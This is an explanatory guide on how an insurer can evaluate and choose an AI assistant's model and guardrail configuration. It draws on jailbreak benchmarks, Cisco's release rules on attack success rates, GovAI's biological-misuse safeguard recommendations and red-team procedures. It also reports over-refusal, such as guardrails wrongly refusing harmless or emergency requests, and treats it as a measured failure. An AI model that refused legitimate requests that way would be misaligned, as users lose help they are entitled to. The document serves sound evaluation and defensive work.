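F5 calls the fourth column a ratio, but a weighted sum, 0.6 × CASI ÷ 100 + 0.4 × performance, reproduces every score in the August CASI table. M3 is easier to attack than Haiku 4.5 but ranks higher because its better performance outweighs its weaker security. If security had a weight of 0.75, Haiku 4.5 would rank higher.

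The cost of security seems to be the model's price divided by its CASI score expressed as a fraction, so Fable 5's cost of security of 61.22 corresponds to a price of about $60. Among models with high CASI scores, ranking by this metric is almost the same as ranking by price. A $1 model with a poor CASI score of 40 would have a cost of security of 2.50, which looks better than Haiku 4.5's 6.16.

The insurer should be careful with the performance column too. It comes from general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so a model that often refused harmless questions about burglary could still do well. Its scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the models. Between January and February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5's performance fell from 59.9% to 43.0%, presumably because F5 changed the tests. Its combined score on the agent leaderboard fell from 0.83 to 0.76, although its security score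 was unchanged.

The index is most useful for its separate columns. A buyer who wants a single number would do better with the monthly loss formula, which uses weights in dollars.

### When an average is the wrong tool

In an expected-loss calculation, a small chance of a catastrophe counts the same as a modest, certain cost. Suppose an attacker could, very rarely, copy the insurer's entire claims database, which would cost the insurer $5 million. If the chance is 1 in 2,000 a month with C and 1 in 10,000 with A, the monthly expected loss rises by $2,500 for C and $500 for A. C is still cheaper by about $1,000 a month.

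That conclusion depends on C's monthly chance of a breach, which no one can measure. If it were 1 in 1,000, A would be the better choice, and no test the insurer could afford would distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. The insurer can correct its estimates of common failures by counting them, but it might have no data on this one until a breach happens.

Deciding by the average also makes sense only if the insurer can absorb a bad month and make up for it later. At 1 in 2,000 a month, the chance of losing the database within five years is about 3%. A large insurer might accept that risk, but the loss could put a small one out of business. Customers whose medical claims leaked would get none of the money saved by choosing C, so it is hard to justify counting that saving against their loss.

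For harms like these, the insurer should set a limit that it won't relax for any saving, and then use expected loss to choose among the configurations that meet it. Since it can't verify a rate of one in several thousand months, it should base the limit on things it can check. For example, the database should return only the logged-in customer's records, and the assistant should have no tool that exports files in bulk. For universally forbidden content, the condition might be that skilled testers found no universal jailbreak in a stated number of hours.

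One objection with some merit is that a limit just hides a price. If the insurer rejects C because of a 3% limit on ordinary attacks, it pays $3,008 a month to prevent 20 of them, which implies that each costs at least $350. For everyday failures, the insurer should state that price openly and debate it. But nobody knows the price of a catastrophe well enough to use it in a calculation.

Refusing to answer a patient who asks about an overdose can be a grave failure for the clinic, and thousands of quick answers about opening hours do not make up for it. The clinic should therefore set a strict limit on refusals of emergency questions and test these questions separately from others.

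### Judging safeguards against biological misuse

Help with biological weapons is the clearest case for a limit, but developers have no agreed way to show that they meet one. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes seven recommendations, which fall into four groups:

- Developers should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false alarms on harmless prompts. They should also report in a standard way how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
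- They should judge the safeguards separately for each major deployment, not once per model.
- They should say how the requirements will tighten as models give more help with biology, and how they will reassess the safeguards after new findings.
- They should give vetted researchers access for legitimate science, with extra oversight if they relax the model's restrictions.

The request for false alarm figures matters because a developer could otherwise meet any safety limit by blocking all biology questions. Reporting performance after a jailbreak would show whether the jailbreak tax offers any protection.

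The report also gives a preliminary sketch of how to combine the results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. These would be more informative than a single pass mark because they could show that a deployment is adequate against a curious amateur but not against a well-funded group. However, most current tests examine the safeguards in the model and provide little information about access controls or monitoring after release. Like any combined score, a safeguard level could also hide a weak layer behind strong ones.

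### Release rules

For the buyer of a finished model, the more pressing question is often whether to accept the next version. Cisco proposes three rules, based on its tests of 15 closed models:

1. Publish the attack success rate for each of five conversational strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation, with every model release.
2. Hold a release for review if attack success rises by more than 3 percentage points on any of the three most effective single-message techniques or the three weakest content types.
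3. Review any model by hand if its success rates for single messages and for conversations differ by more than 15 points in either direction.

Cisco chose 3 points because the largest margin of error for any model's single-message rate was 2.11 points. But that margin applies to a model's overall rate, from 2,006 prompts, and a single technique has a wider margin because it has fewer prompts. If a technique succeeded on 30% of 200 prompts and the two releases' results were independent, chance would produce a rise of more than 3 points about one time in four. With six such checks, many releases would trigger a needless review. Running the same prompts on both versions would reduce this noise, and the insurer could use a margin wider than 3 points for its smaller groups of tests.

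The 15-point rule would have flagged eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, the hardest to jailbreak in conversation. A model that failed 60% of the tests of each kind would not be flagged. The rule is useful for identifying models whose headline figure is misleading, but it is unreliable as a safety test.

Cisco also suggests that buyers ask the vendor for both success rates or, if it has none, commission an independent test of conversations before approving the model. Even if the vendor supplied both rates for its bare model, the insurer's system prompt and guardrails would still be untested.

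### A buyer's right to test

A contract clause from the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, has given the government rights of this kind since 19 October 2026. The clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The agency adopted the clause as a deviation from its normal regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow.

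According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may run automated assessments of a model's safety, truthfulness and bias, and may suspend its use at any time. A contractor must also give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful.

Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after the weaker guardrails are in use. He recommends that private buyers copy two other parts of the clause. One lets the government run its own benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users. The other requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to offer a replacement model alongside the old one before switching, for at least 30 days if it is a major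 version and 15 if it is a minor one.

These terms let the buyer test the model but don't set a score it must reach. "Safety" could cover resistance to jailbreaks, but the government has to test for it itself. The terms also leave a gap when the contractor resells another company's model. If that company retires the model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. An insurer that buys its assistant from an integrator would be in the same position, with much less bargaining power than the US government.

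### From a long list to one configuration

The insurer should write down its limits and dollar values before it sees any results. If it waits, the people who favour a particular model will be tempted to choose weights that make it win. It can then work through the candidates in this order:

1. Screen on public results. Drop models that do very badly in tests close to the intended use, and any that cost too much even if they never failed. Keep models with similar scores, because their order can reverse in another setting.
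2. Build each remaining candidate as it would run, with its system prompt, tools, reasoning level and guardrails.
3. Attack every candidate with the insurer's own goals and the same effort.
4. Measure fidelity on exactly the same build.
5. Remove candidates that break a limit or that another candidate dominates, then compare the expected losses of the rest.
6. Try the winner on a small share of real traffic before switching over completely.

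Specialist evaluators also prefer to have the complete system built before they test it. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will deploy, including tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do if someone defeated them. The insurer usually can't get such a version, but it can test with and without its own guardrail to see how much of the system's safety depends on it.

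Equal effort means the same goals, the same number of attempts and the same hours from equally skilled testers. The testers should test the candidates in different orders, because tricks they discover on the first will help them with the next. They should record when each success came, since two models can have the same final success rate even when one took more effort to jailbreak, as Ehghaghi and colleagues found.

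Running the fidelity test on the same build as the attack test prevents the common mistake of combining results from different settings. Suppose a guardrail lets through 4% of attacks and refuses 2% of harmless conversations on its strict setting, but lets through 12% of attacks and refuses 0.3% of harmless conversations on its loose setting. A vendor could truthfully advertise rates "as low as" 4% and 0.3%, even though neither setting achieves both.

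The trial on real traffic can measure small differences in refusal rates. If the insurer sends 5% of its conversations to C for a month, it will see about 50,000 conversations and about 450 wrong refusals, enough to measure the rate of wrong refusals to within about 0.08 percentage points. A test on 1,000 requests is far less precise. Staff need to read only the refused conversations to find the wrong refusals. The trial should come after the attack tests, because any failure will affect real customers.

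### Testing again after every change

A new model version, an edited system prompt, an added tool or a different filter threshold each creates a new configuration, but the insurer doesn't have to repeat every test each time. For a change in the system prompt's wording, it could run a fixed set of a few hundred attacks and harmless requests overnight. A new model needs the full test, including new attacks written for it. The insurer should also run the short test on a schedule, because vendors can update filters without any action on its part.

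A guardrail that worked well with the old model may behave differently with the new one. In Mia and colleagues' tests, a defence called Erase-and-Check refused 2.8% of safe requests when the agent's final replies came from Qwen3.5-4B and 46.8% when they came from Llama 3.1 8B. PARDEN, another defence, refused 50.0% with Qwen and 17.6% with Llama. An insurer that changed the model and repeated only its attack tests could miss a jump in refusals of safe requests.

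It should run the old configuration again next to the new one, because the test itself can change between runs. In F5 Labs' monthly results, Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, had a CASI score of 92.37 in May 2026, 77.58 in June, 81.13 in July and 93.18 in August. Published weights don't change from month to month, and several other models' scores also dipped in June and recovered by August, so the most likely cause is a change in the attacks or the scoring. Someone who compared a new model's June score with the old model's May score would have mistaken the effect of that change for a weakness in the new model.

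The old model won't always be available for that comparison. According to Zava, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation dashboard on the day Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire, so a team using both would have had to rebuild its tests while testing the new model. The insurer should keep its test cases, attack records and scoring instructions on its own systems, and start the comparison as soon as a retirement notice arrives.
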